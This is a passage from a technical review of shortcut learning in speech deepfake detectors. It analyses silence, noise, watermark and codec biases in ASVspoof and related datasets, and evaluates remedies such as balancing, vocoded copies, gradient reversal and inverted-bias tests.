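| Training files | 35.05% | 45.52% |
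| Training and test files | 18.65% | 19.73% |

The rise from 1.39% to 18.65% mixes at least three things: the lost duration cue, the lost evidence inside the silence, and any damage from cutting and joining the speech. A rough calculation shows how large the first could be. By the bell-curve formula, trimming lowered the distance $d$ between the classes from 4.4 to 1.8. When independent pieces of evidence combine in the best possible way, their squared distances add up, so the lost evidence was worth

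$$\sqrt{4.4^2-1.8^2}\approx 4.0.$$

The duration of the opening silence alone gives an EER of 15.12%, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.1 standard deviations. Measured in squared separation, that is roughly a quarter of the loss. The rest must come from the silence at the end, the pauses between words, what the silences contain, and the damage. A quarter is probably too low, because these cues are surely not independent and AASIST may use durations better than the tiny network did.

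Damage from the cuts seems to explain only a small part of the loss. Müller and Debus trimmed only the ends of the files, which creates no joins within the speech. Their AASIST trained on the original files had an EER of 13.8% on unmarked test files, or $d\approx2.2$. Most of the loss therefore comes from the ends of the files, though the two teams used different training setups and perhaps different versions of AASIST.

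It is still unclear whether the duration or the content of the silence at the ends of recordings matters more. Equalising the length of silence in the two classes while keeping the original background sound would answer this, because it would remove only the duration cue. Müller and colleagues recommend distributing silence evenly between the classes in datasets that include it.

On test files trimmed of silence, the EER was 25.14% after ordinary training and 18.65% after training without silence. A detector that cannot rely on silence seems to learn more from the speech, as the watermark experiment also suggested, though part of the gap could come from the mismatch between ordinary training files and trimmed test files. Training without silence and then testing with it gave the highest EER, nearly double 18.65%, so the detector had not simply learned to ignore silence. Its training files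 had no long silences, while the test files did, mostly in genuine speech.

### Predicting the label from noise or silence alone

The tiny network trained on durations is what Sahidullah and colleagues call a nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from one property that should be irrelevant. For the 2019 data, they used two measurements per file, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio and the share of non-speech. For each measurement, they fitted one Gaussian mixture to the genuine training files and another to the spoofed ones. A test file's score $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihoods under the two models. The EER should be 50% if the property carries no information about the label.

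The measured EER was 34.14% for the noise level and 20.45% for the share of non-speech. The article nevertheless calls the effect of noise more pronounced, and bases this on the average difference $d_\ell$ between genuine and spoofed scores, which is 1.430 for noise and 0.256 for non-speech. But a difference between means says little without the spread of the scores around them. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$,

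$$\text{EER}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d_\ell}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The article lists 1.739 and 0.162 as variances. If they are standard deviations, the formula gives EERs of 34.1% and 21.5%, very close to the measured ones. If they are variances, it gives 29% and 37%, which match neither measured value. The article's label is therefore probably wrong, and the share of non-speech is the stronger cue.

A nuisance classifier shows that a cue exists, and a further step is needed to show that a detector's scores follow it. The regression that served earlier to compare the GMM with AASIST also has a slope on $\ell$ for each class:

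| Estimate | GMM, noise | GMM, non-speech | AASIST with RawBoost, noise | AASIST with RawBoost, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between classes at $\ell=0$ | 2.83 | 1.47 | 9.49 | 7.63 |
| Slope, genuine files | −0.38 | 3.78 | −0.18 | 3.89 |
| Slope, spoofed files | 0.07 | −2.67 | −0.07 | −1.49 |

They conclude from the larger slopes that the share of non-speech influences the detectors more than noise does. The slopes exaggerate the difference. If the spreads above are standard deviations, $\ell$ varies about eleven times less for non-speech than for noise. A change of one standard deviation then moves the GMM's score for genuine speech by about 0.6 points for non-speech and 0.7 for noise. For AASIST, the changes are 0.6 and 0.3 points.

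The first row is better evidence. Files with $\ell=0$ have a share of non-speech that favours neither class. For these files, the gap between the GMM's scores for genuine and spoofed speech is about half as large as for files with a neutral noise level, and AASIST's gap is a fifth smaller.

The negative slopes for spoofed files mean that fakes with more silence scored lower. A detector that simply added points for genuine-looking amounts of silence would have scored them higher. Perhaps detectors use the silence of fakes in another way, for example by finding flaws in it. The regression is also observational, and generators that leave unusual pauses may have other faults that lower the scores. Adjusting for the attack algorithm removes such effects only on average.

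### Class differences in newer datasets

Rubio and colleagues compared whole datasets in a similar way. They measured eleven properties of every recording, covering non-speech, energy and signal quality, and calculated how far apart the two classes are on each. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the property in genuine and spoofed speech and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A property that separates the classes in training but not in the evaluation set is a shortcut that will stop working.

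In the 2019 data, the non-speech properties strongly separate genuine speech from fakes in both training and evaluation, so a detector that relies on them does well in the official test. The separation is weaker in the 2021 telephone data, where the organisers cut much of the silence before genuine speech and the fakes did not change. The strength of the cue also depends on the generator, and for several attacks the length of the opening silence alone is almost enough to tell the fakes from genuine speech.

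The signal quality measures stayed close to zero everywhere, and Rubio and colleagues conclude that they do not act as shortcuts. This is hard to reconcile with the EER of 34.14% from noise level on the 2019 data, unless the two teams measured noise very differently.

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 responded to the criticism of silence. According to Rubio and colleagues, they trimmed the non-speech parts of the evaluation files and normalised their energy, and almost no non-speech differences between the classes remain in those files. The training files were not treated this way, so their classes still differ in silence and energy. Adding these files to the 2019 training data therefore strengthened the bias, both in non-speech and in the power differences mentioned earlier.

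This design makes the evaluation more informative, because a detector cannot get a low EER by relying on silence. But the detector can still learn the shortcut in training, and a developer who trains on these files and tests only on the official evaluation set may mistake the resulting errors for a weakness against new attacks. The shortcut could also become active again when the detector is used on real recordings that start with silence. Rubio and colleagues trained a detector with RawBoost on both datasets, but inserting silence before the 2019 fakes still affected it badly.

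In some datasets that combine video and speech, real and fake files have a cruder difference, their size. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) predicted whether a file was real or fake from its size, without opening it. On the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge data, which has more than a million videos, size alone gave an AUC of 70.13%, and size divided by duration gave 91.20%. On FakeAVCeleb the figures were 66.34% and 85.76%. On DFDC, size alone gave 49.97%, no better than chance, so fakes are not inherently larger.

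The cause of the difference is unknown. In the first two datasets, the fakes derive from existing videos, and saving a video a second time can change its compression. It is also unknown whether the difference leaves traces in the decoded picture and sound, which are all that most detectors receive. A simple classifier given only size and duration reached an AUC of about 85% when trained on the million videos and tested on FakeAVCeleb, and 87% in the opposite direction. Testing on another dataset can therefore miss a shortcut if both datasets have the same kind of bias.

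### Watermarked speech in the training data

Silence became uneven through habits of developers and recording engineers. Watermarks can do the same through a well-meant safeguard. Chatterbox, a free speech generator from the company Resemble AI, puts the PerTh watermark into every clip it produces by default. Anybody who collects recent synthetic speech for training may therefore collect the watermark too, while the genuine recordings have none. Müller and Debus built this situation on purpose with the 2019 data, as described earlier, and then looked for it in a commercial detector. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI.)

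They distinguish three failures of a detector trained on watermarked fakes. The first, described earlier, is poorer performance on ordinary recordings. The second, which they call strip-to-evade, occurs when fakes lose their watermark. In the 2019 test, the detector accepted 80% of the stripped fakes at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 37% for a detector trained on the original files. Removing the watermark also raised the EERs of Nes2Net and TCM-ADD from less than 1% to 20.2% and 21.9%, respectively.

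The third failure, mark-to-frame, is the most serious for innocent speakers. An attacker adds a watermark to a real recording so that a detector classifies it as fake. The EERs of 16.4% and 74.6% in the earlier table come from two detectors on the same test, though the paper's summary describes the attack as raising EER from 16% to 75%. The detector trained on watermarked fakes rejected 58% of the watermarked genuine recordings, whether or not the fakes in the test had a watermark.

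An attacker can exploit this more easily than uneven background noise. Müller and Debus cite a review of 22 watermarking schemes and 109 ways of attacking them, in which no scheme survived every distortion. They also cite a study in which attackers almost always succeeded in replacing a legitimate watermark with a forged one. Passing speech through a voice conversion system can also erase the watermark.

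For the commercial test, they built a collection of about 7,000 clips from 1,400 utterances in English, German, French and Mandarin. The synthetic speech came from six generators with their own watermarking switched off, and the genuine speech from two public collections. They then added each watermark afterwards, so the marked and unmarked versions of a clip differ only in the watermark. They sent 100 genuine English clips in each version to the detector, which returns a "fakeness" score between 0% and 100%:

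| Watermark on genuine speech | Clips labelled fake | Mean fakeness score |
|---|---|---|
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| All four watermarks | 8% | 15.9% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |

Müller and Debus argue that the errors depend on the detector's exposure to each watermark in training. The vendor's account of its training data supports this for PerTh. The evidence for the other watermarks is weak, because the difference between 4% and 7% of 100 clips is three recordings, and the detector's exposure to SilentCipher and AudioSeal is a guess. Oddly, all the watermarks together had less effect than PerTh alone. They may partly mask one another, or the difference may be due to chance.

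Because strip-to-evade did not work on this detector, its shortcut harmed only genuine speakers, and a test on fakes alone would have missed it.

To remove the shortcut, Müller and Debus trained AASIST on the original 2019 data together with a second copy in which every file, genuine and spoofed, had the PerTh watermark. Half of each class was now watermarked, so by the odds calculation the watermark multiplied the odds of a fake by exactly 1 and gave no information. These are the EERs on test files without watermarks, averaged over three training runs:

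| Test data | Original training data | Watermarked fakes | Both classes half watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| 2021 telephone | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

The differences between the first and last columns are smaller than the variation between training runs. The share of genuine speech wrongly flagged as fake also changed by less than one percentage point when the speech was watermarked.

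The repair works only if the developer knows which watermark is in the data and can add it to other recordings. PerTh, AudioSeal, WavMark and SilentCipher have public software that developers can use to add these watermarks. If a company marks its synthetic speech with a secret method, outsiders cannot put the same mark on genuine recordings, so the developer would have to remove the mark from the fakes or leave that company's speech out of the training data.

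## Ways to remove the bias and what they cost

Müller and Debus removed their watermark shortcut by making the watermark equally common in real and fake files, so it no longer changed the odds that a file was fake. The same balancing works for a codec, a noise level or a long silence. Many popular remedies only approach this balance, and some leave half of the cue intact.

### How augmentation changes the odds

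In the earlier example, 95% of the spoofed training files and 5% of the genuine ones went through MP3 compression. Signs of MP3 add ln 19, or 2.94, to the log-odds that a file is fake, and their absence subtracts 2.94.

Augmentation usually means distorting a random share of the training files in both classes. Suppose the developer compresses a random half of all files. The share of files with MP3 marks becomes

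$$0.5+0.5\times0.95=0.975\ \text{(spoofed)},\qquad 0.5+0.5\times0.05=0.525\ \text{(genuine)}.$$

Signs of MP3 now add only ln(0.975/0.525), or 0.62. But 47.5% of the genuine files and 2.5% of the spoofed ones are still uncompressed, which is still a ratio of 19. Almost half of the genuine training files therefore keep a cue as strong as before. Compressing 90% of the files would make uncompressed ones rarer but would not change this ratio.

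Adding clean data has the opposite effect. In the table, the added dataset is as large as the original, has the same mix of classes and contains no MP3 files:

| Treatment | Spoofed files with MP3 | Genuine files with MP3 | Log-odds of a fake, MP3 present | Log-odds of a fake, MP3 absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | +2.94 | −2.94 |
| Compress a random half of all files | 97.5% | 52.5% | +0.62 | −2.94 |
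| Add a clean dataset | 47.5% | 2.5% | +2.94 | −0.62 |
| Compress genuine files until the shares match | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Compress every file | 100% | 100% | 0 | does not occur |

Only the last two treatments remove the cue, and both have drawbacks. Matching the shares of compressed files leaves only 129 of the 2,580 genuine files in the 2019 training set uncompressed, so the detector learns little about clean human speech. Compressing every file leaves none, so the training data won't match what users submit if their recordings are clean.

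The calculation also assumes that all MP3 files look alike. If the fakes were compressed with a different encoder or at different bit rates from the genuine files, some of the cue survives. Similarly, RawBoost failed against one-sided white noise because its distortions did not match the noise closely enough.

The watermark repair started from clean files, and the same method would not work on data that is already biased. If every collected fake has the mark, adding a marked copy of each file puts the mark on all of the fakes and half of the genuine recordings. Any file without the mark is then genuine. The developer would have to mark all the genuine files or find unmarked fakes.

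Another option is to weight the files, which leaves the audio unchanged. In the MP3 example, the developer can give each file from the rare 5% a weight of 10 and every other file a weight of 0.53, so that compressed and uncompressed files count equally within each class. By the standard formula for weighted samples, this reduces the effective number of genuine files from 2,580 to 490. A large network can also memorise the 129 heavily weighted recordings, after which training on them no longer improves it.

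### Inserting silence after five kinds of training

The 2019 data has no such simple MP3 bias, but its genuine files have longer silences than its fake ones. Rubio and colleagues tested the five training recipes compared earlier to see how well they protect XLS-R detectors against this bias. Their detectors use a graph network called RawGAT-ST as the classifier.

Two of the recipes use the broader augmentation, which trims silence, adds echo and noise, simulates codecs, applies RawBoost and blanks out short stretches of audio. Each step runs with a fixed probability, and a fifth of the files pass through unchanged.

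Rubio and colleagues inserted four seconds of digital silence or white noise into the 2019 evaluation files, either in the fakes only or in both classes. They kept the threshold that gave the lowest detection cost on the unaltered files. The table again shows their relative changes converted to absolute costs, for insertions at the start of the file. A useless system would have a cost of about 1.

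| XLS-R detector | Unaltered | Silence before fakes | Silence before both | Noise before fakes | Noise before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.109 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 data, broader chain | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, RawBoost | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
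| Fine-tuned, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, broader chain | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Silence before the fakes raises the detection cost of the fine-tuned RawBoost detector trained on 2019 data more than 60-fold, while with the broader chain the cost rises by only about half. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the broader chain fully decouples detectors from non-speech. However, the two detectors end up with similar costs, about 0.26 for RawBoost and 0.30 for the broader chain. The broader-chain detector started at 0.203, so it had much less room to get worse. The 0.26 is also imprecise, because RawBoost's published starting cost of 0.004 is rounded and could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which puts the final cost between 0.23 and 0.29.

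The broader chain weakened the shortcut, cutting the absolute rise from about 0.26 to 0.10. The odds calculation suggests that some of the effect remains because trimming a random share of the files in both classes makes long silences rarer but leaves each surviving one just as strong a sign of genuine speech.

With ASVspoof 5 data added, the RawBoost detector's cost still rises by more than 18 times its original value when noise precedes the fakes. Rubio and colleagues take this as proof that more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data has the same bias. But this detector has the lowest absolute cost in all four insertion tests. The extra data made it better at detecting synthesis, although it still relied partly on silence.

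Silence or noise before the fakes lowered the detection cost of the detector trained on both datasets with the broader chain. With noise before both classes, however, the cost was 0.91, which makes the detector close to useless. Almost all of that cost must come from rejected genuine speech. A detector trained mostly on trimmed files may treat several seconds without speech as abnormal, which would replace the old shortcut with an error in the opposite direction.

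The results for insertions at the start of a file are hard to interpret. The detectors take about four seconds of audio, and Rubio and colleagues do not explain how they fitted in a file with four extra seconds. If they kept only the opening, hardly any speech would remain. Silence added at the end leaves the speech in place, and it still raised the cost of the RawBoost detector trained on 2019 data by 44 times its original value.

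The broader chain raised the detection cost on unaltered files from 0.004 to 0.203, but Rubio and colleagues changed six processing steps at once, so the rise does not measure the effect of trimming alone. Part of the rise comes from losing an unearned advantage, since the 2019 evaluation files have the same uneven silence as the training files. But the broader chain also did worse than RawBoost on the 2021 telephone data (0.442 against 0.302), where the silence cue is weaker and the chain's simulated codecs should have helped. With silence before the fakes, the detection cost was 0.57 for the broader chain and 0.47 for RawBoost.

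Trimming silence can also make some kinds of fake speech harder to detect, even after retraining the detector. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this for speech from end-to-end text-to-speech systems, which turn text into a waveform with a single model.

### Making fakes out of the genuine recordings

A developer can make the fakes from the genuine files instead of correcting an uneven dataset, so that the two classes match from the start. In *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, Wang and Yamagishi (2022) computed a spectrogram of each genuine recording, which maps the energy in each frequency band over time. They used a neural vocoder to rebuild a waveform from the spectrogram and labelled the result as spoofed. The copy has the same words and speaker as the original and almost exactly the same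 timing, so the length of a silence no longer predicts the label.

Four vocoders, applied to the 2,580 genuine files of the 2019 training set, produced 10,320 fakes. Each genuine file shared a training batch with its four vocoded copies, and an added contrastive loss pulled the representations of files in the same class together and pushed the two classes apart. Because the copies have the same timing as the original, the loss could compare them moment by moment. The detector was a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with a simple classifier. All the results below include RawBoost and are averages of three training runs.

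| Test data | EER, 2019 fakes | EER, vocoded copies | EER, vocoded copies, paired with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation | 0.22% | 3.46% | 2.21% |
| 2019 evaluation, silence trimmed | 9.16% | 6.09% | 3.79% |
| 2021 telephone | 3.63% | 16.55% | 17.90% |
| 2021 telephone, silence trimmed | 21.18% | 19.37% | 14.57% |
| 2021 deepfake | 3.65% | 9.60% | 5.04% |
| 2021 deepfake, silence trimmed | 13.64% | 14.29% | 7.78% |
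| In-the-Wild | 16.17% | 12.08% | 7.55% |

Training on paired data raises the EER by about two percentage points on the original 2019 evaluation files but more than halves it on the trimmed files. By the bell-curve formula, trimming reduces the distance between the classes by 3.0 for the detector trained on the 2019 fakes, but only by 0.5 for the one trained on paired copies. This is good evidence that training on pairs removed most of the reliance on silence.

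The detector trained on paired data did badly on the 2021 telephone files, and Wang and Yamagishi suggest adding codecs to the training data. Some of the gap between the two detectors probably comes from silence that helps the other one, because the detector trained on paired data does better than the other on the trimmed telephone files.

The developer does not need to know which recording conditions differ between the classes, since a vocoded copy keeps many of the conditions of its original. But the resynthesis can add new differences. Wang and Yamagishi first used vocoders that work at 24,000 samples per second, so they had to upsample the 16,000-sample recordings and then downsample the results. Only the fakes went through this conversion. On the trimmed 2019 files, the detector's EER was 23.29%, compared with 16.16% for vocoders that needed no conversion. The two sets also used different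 vocoders, but an experiment with a single vocoder at both rates supported the explanation that the conversion raised the EER.

Compressed source recordings could cause a similar problem. A vocoder builds a new waveform, so the vocoded copy might lose some of the codec artifacts that remain in the genuine file. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Vocoded training data also requires a strong detector. Training on Wang and Yamagishi's best vocoded set raised AASIST's EER on the 2019 evaluation data from 1.54% to 39.79%, and that of an LCNN with LFCC features from 3.32% to 29.68%. Even the wav2vec detector did worse on fakes from vocoders that generate one sample at a time, a type missing from its training data. Their follow-up, *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure* (2023), used vocoders to create more than 9,000 hours of fakes from the YouTube interviews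 in VoxCeleb2. Further training the speech network on this data improved detection across several test sets taken together.

Nguyen-Le, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *AFSS*, extended the idea to voice conversion. A normal voice conversion system changes one speaker into another, so a detector could learn to look for mixed traces of two speakers. AFSS avoids this by converting a speaker into the same speaker:

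1. Take a genuine recording and make a slightly altered version with a small pitch shift, a change of speed, a mild distortion or RawBoost.
2. Give both to the voice conversion system, with the original as the speech to convert and the altered version as the target voice.
3. Label the output as spoofed. It has the original words and speaker, plus the marks of the conversion.

A second set of fakes comes from four vocoders, much as in Wang and Yamagishi's work, with RawBoost applied afterward. The method needs no collected fakes. Nguyen-Le and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on the genuine 2019 recordings and the fakes made from them. Its EER averaged 5.45% over seven test sets, compared with 6.77% for the best of the five earlier detectors in their comparison.

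In one test, Nguyen-Le and colleagues replaced voice conversion within a speaker with conversion between speakers. The EER rose from 2.70% to 55.98% on In-the-Wild and from 1.23% to 33.11% on WaveFake, a collection of vocoder output. They attribute this to speaker bias, but they describe the comparison only as a standard conversion baseline. If it also lacked the vocoder fakes, that alone could explain much of the increase on WaveFake.

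The low WaveFake figure is probably too optimistic, because WaveFake contains output from two of the four vocoders used in training and Nguyen-Le and colleagues compared settings directly on the test sets. On WaveFake, the EER ranged from 1.23% to 14.10% depending on the strength of the alterations. On the two 2021 subsets without silence, AFSS had EERs of 12.35% and 6.92%, and another detector did slightly better on each.

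AFSS ensures that neither the speaker nor the words reveal whether a recording is genuine or fake. The paper's claim to eliminate bias completely goes too far, since recording conditions can still differ. The paper describes applying RawBoost to the vocoded fakes but does not mention applying it to the genuine files. If only the fakes were distorted, the detector could learn to recognise the distortion. Nguyen-Le and colleagues suspect that, at high RawBoost strengths, the model learns the distortions instead of the marks of synthesis.

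Papers disagree on how to label real recordings that have been resynthesised by a neural codec. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* proposes passing both real and fake recordings through the codec, keeping their original labels, and training on each original with its resynthesised version. Training with one codec, BigCodec, lowered the average EER over seven neural codecs from 23.53% to 19.21% on In-the-Wild, but raised the EER on the original In-the-Wild files from 8.28% to 9.29%. For codecs designed for speech synthesis, *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* found that labelling resynthesised real recordings as fake was more effective, because a detector can then use the marks these codecs leave to recognise generated speech. Balancing a condition across the two classes is only appropriate when the condition is irrelevant to whether a recording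 is fake, so the developer has to decide whether a codec's marks count as evidence of a fake.

### Training against a dataset label

The methods so far change the training data. Gradient reversal changes the training objective instead. The network gets a second classifier that tries to predict an unwanted property from the same internal representation that the detector uses. This second classifier trains normally. When its error signal reaches the shared network, the training software flips the sign, so the shared network learns to make the unwanted property hard to predict. The gradient for the shared parameters is

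$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{spoof}}-\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{property}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversal.

Liang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, combined twelve datasets with 4.9 million training files. Labels for codec or language were missing or inconsistent, so they used the name of the dataset as the unwanted property, with $\lambda=0.1$. They also tried the opposite approach, multitask learning, which trains the network to recognise the dataset and class together. They tested an XLS-R detector on fourteen test sets and reported both the average of the separate EERs and a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all the sets.

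| Training | Average EER | Pooled EER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.48% | 12.60% |
| Gradient reversal, dataset labels | 9.38% | 11.93% |
| Gradient reversal, language labels | 11.19% | 12.94% |
| Multitask learning, dataset and class labels | 8.24% | 13.05% |

Gradient reversal made the scores slightly more comparable across datasets, which lowers the pooled EER, but it hardly improved detection within each set. The EER fell from 5.21% to 3.06% on In-the-Wild, but some results got much worse, including on the 2021 telephone data, where the EER rose from 10.94% to 13.71%. Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) describes a similar method in which the dataset is also the unwanted property.

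Dataset labels can be used without knowing what the bias is, but they are a poor substitute for that knowledge. If genuine files have longer silences in every dataset, silence does not help to predict the dataset, so gradient reversal does not train the detector to ignore it. Gradient reversal can also remove too much. LibriSpeech, one of the twelve datasets, contains only genuine speech, so removing information about the dataset also removes some of the evidence that a file is genuine.

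With a label for the condition itself, this conflict can be severe. In the MP3 example with equally large classes, 95% of the compressed files and 5% of the uncompressed ones are fake. A detector whose answers are independent of the codec must call the same share $p$ of both groups fake. For any $p$ between 0.05 and 0.95, its accuracy on the training data is at most

$$\tfrac12\big[(p+0.05)+(1.05-p)\big]=55\%.$$

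Strong gradient reversal would penalize even a perfect detector of synthesis traces, along with the shortcut, because the detector's outputs would agree with the codec 95% of the time. The developer can avoid this conflict by balancing the data first, or by reversing the gradient separately within genuine and spoofed speech, so that the network only has to remove codec differences between files of the same class.

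### Training on many datasets

Combining datasets is the most popular remedy and the easiest, since the developer does not have to identify the bias. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) found that the average EER over ten test sets fell from 8.78% with two training datasets to 3.29% with twelve. But on data from ADD 2023, a Chinese deepfake challenge, the EER rose from 12.57% with six datasets to 16.18% with eight before falling to 6.44% with twelve. Huang and colleagues attribute the temporary rise to the dominance of the largest datasets.

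They therefore group the fakes by generator and source recordings, and take at most a fixed number from each group. They then choose genuine speech from each source in proportion to the fakes made from it. With enough genuine files, the share of fakes is the same for every source, so recognising a source's microphone or room does not help the detector. This applies the balancing principle to a whole collection, but it does not balance pauses or levels that the generators add.

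With a limit of 500 files per group, the detector trained on about 200 hours of audio, 3% of the total, and had an average EER of 2.77%. Training on all 6,400 hours but sampling the groups more evenly gave an average EER of 2.34%. Huang and colleagues did not measure separately how much of the gain came from balancing the sources.

The method requires the source and generator of each file, which many collections do not record. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) found that the variety of generation methods matters more than the amount of data. *AUDETER* (2025), which pairs nearly three million synthetic clips with real speech, reports that ordinary training on diverse fakes can hurt performance and proposes introducing the data in stages.

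The Amphion Team (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, measured the effect of each part of its training recipe on fourteen test sets. Each row adds to the one above, except that the broader distortions replace RawBoost alone:

| Training recipe | Pooled EER | EER, ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged datasets, random sampling | 7.16% | 19.65% |
| Equal sampling of generators and sources | 6.46% | 17.84% |
| Extra genuine speech from five collections | 5.44% | 13.63% |
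| RawBoost | 5.90% | 17.81% |
| Broader distortions | 1.45% | 1.41% |

The broader distortions made by far the largest difference. The software applies one or two of eight types of distortion to half of the files, including RawBoost, echo, noise, filtering, codecs and lost packets. If the choices are equally likely, about 9% of files get a codec and about 1% get MP3. By the odds calculation, that would lower the evidence from MP3 in the earlier example only from 2.94 to 2.76. The improvement therefore probably comes from greater tolerance of unfamiliar conditions, and a strong bias in the original files could remain. The training data also includes the official training files of several of the test sets.

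When AASIST, a small detector, was trained with the same recipe, its EER on In-the-Wild was 2.23%, compared with 43.01% for the version on the public leaderboard. But its EER on the 2019 data rose from 0.83% to 16.23%. That is close to the error rates of AASIST trained on 2019 files without silence, which suggests that the recipe removed the advantage the detector got from silence. A network with 0.3 million parameters may also be too small to learn so many kinds of speech at once.

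### Checking a remedy with inverted bias

Most of these studies judged their remedies by EERs on other datasets. A lower EER there can come from better detection of synthesis, better tolerance of noise or a weaker shortcut. A test set with inverted bias separates the last of these from the others, and a developer can build one from existing files:

1. Choose test files that have no trace of the suspected condition.
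2. Add the condition to the genuine files only, to the fakes only, to both and to neither.
3. Score all four versions, and measure both error rates at a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Repeat the test on a detector that trained on files without the bias.

The comparison detector is necessary because a condition can worsen a detector's performance even when the detector has learned no shortcut, as MP3 compression of genuine speech did to the light AASIST after clean training. Only damage beyond what the comparison detector shows counts against the remedy.

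A test set with the bias inverted is more sensitive to leftover bias than an ordinary test set. In the bell-curve model with $d=3$, suppose that after a remedy the detector still adds one point to the score of files that share a condition with the genuine training files. On a test set with the same bias as the training data, this bonus lowers the EER from 6.7% to 2.3%, which looks like success. With the bias inverted, it raises the EER to 15.9%.

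Müller and Debus ran such a check on their watermark repair, and the repair passed. A developer who uses an inverted test to choose between remedies needs a second inverted test to evaluate the final result, because the choice will favour whichever remedy happens to fit the first test.

An inverted test can only check a condition that somebody already suspects. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a way to look for unsuspected ones, which is to find the moments that most influence a classifier and search them for recurring sounds. In controlled datasets with five planted biases, the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth too vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind. It raised no false alarms. The experiments did not cover spoofing detection, where the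 method would probably have more trouble with a codec or a fixed level, because these affect every moment equally.
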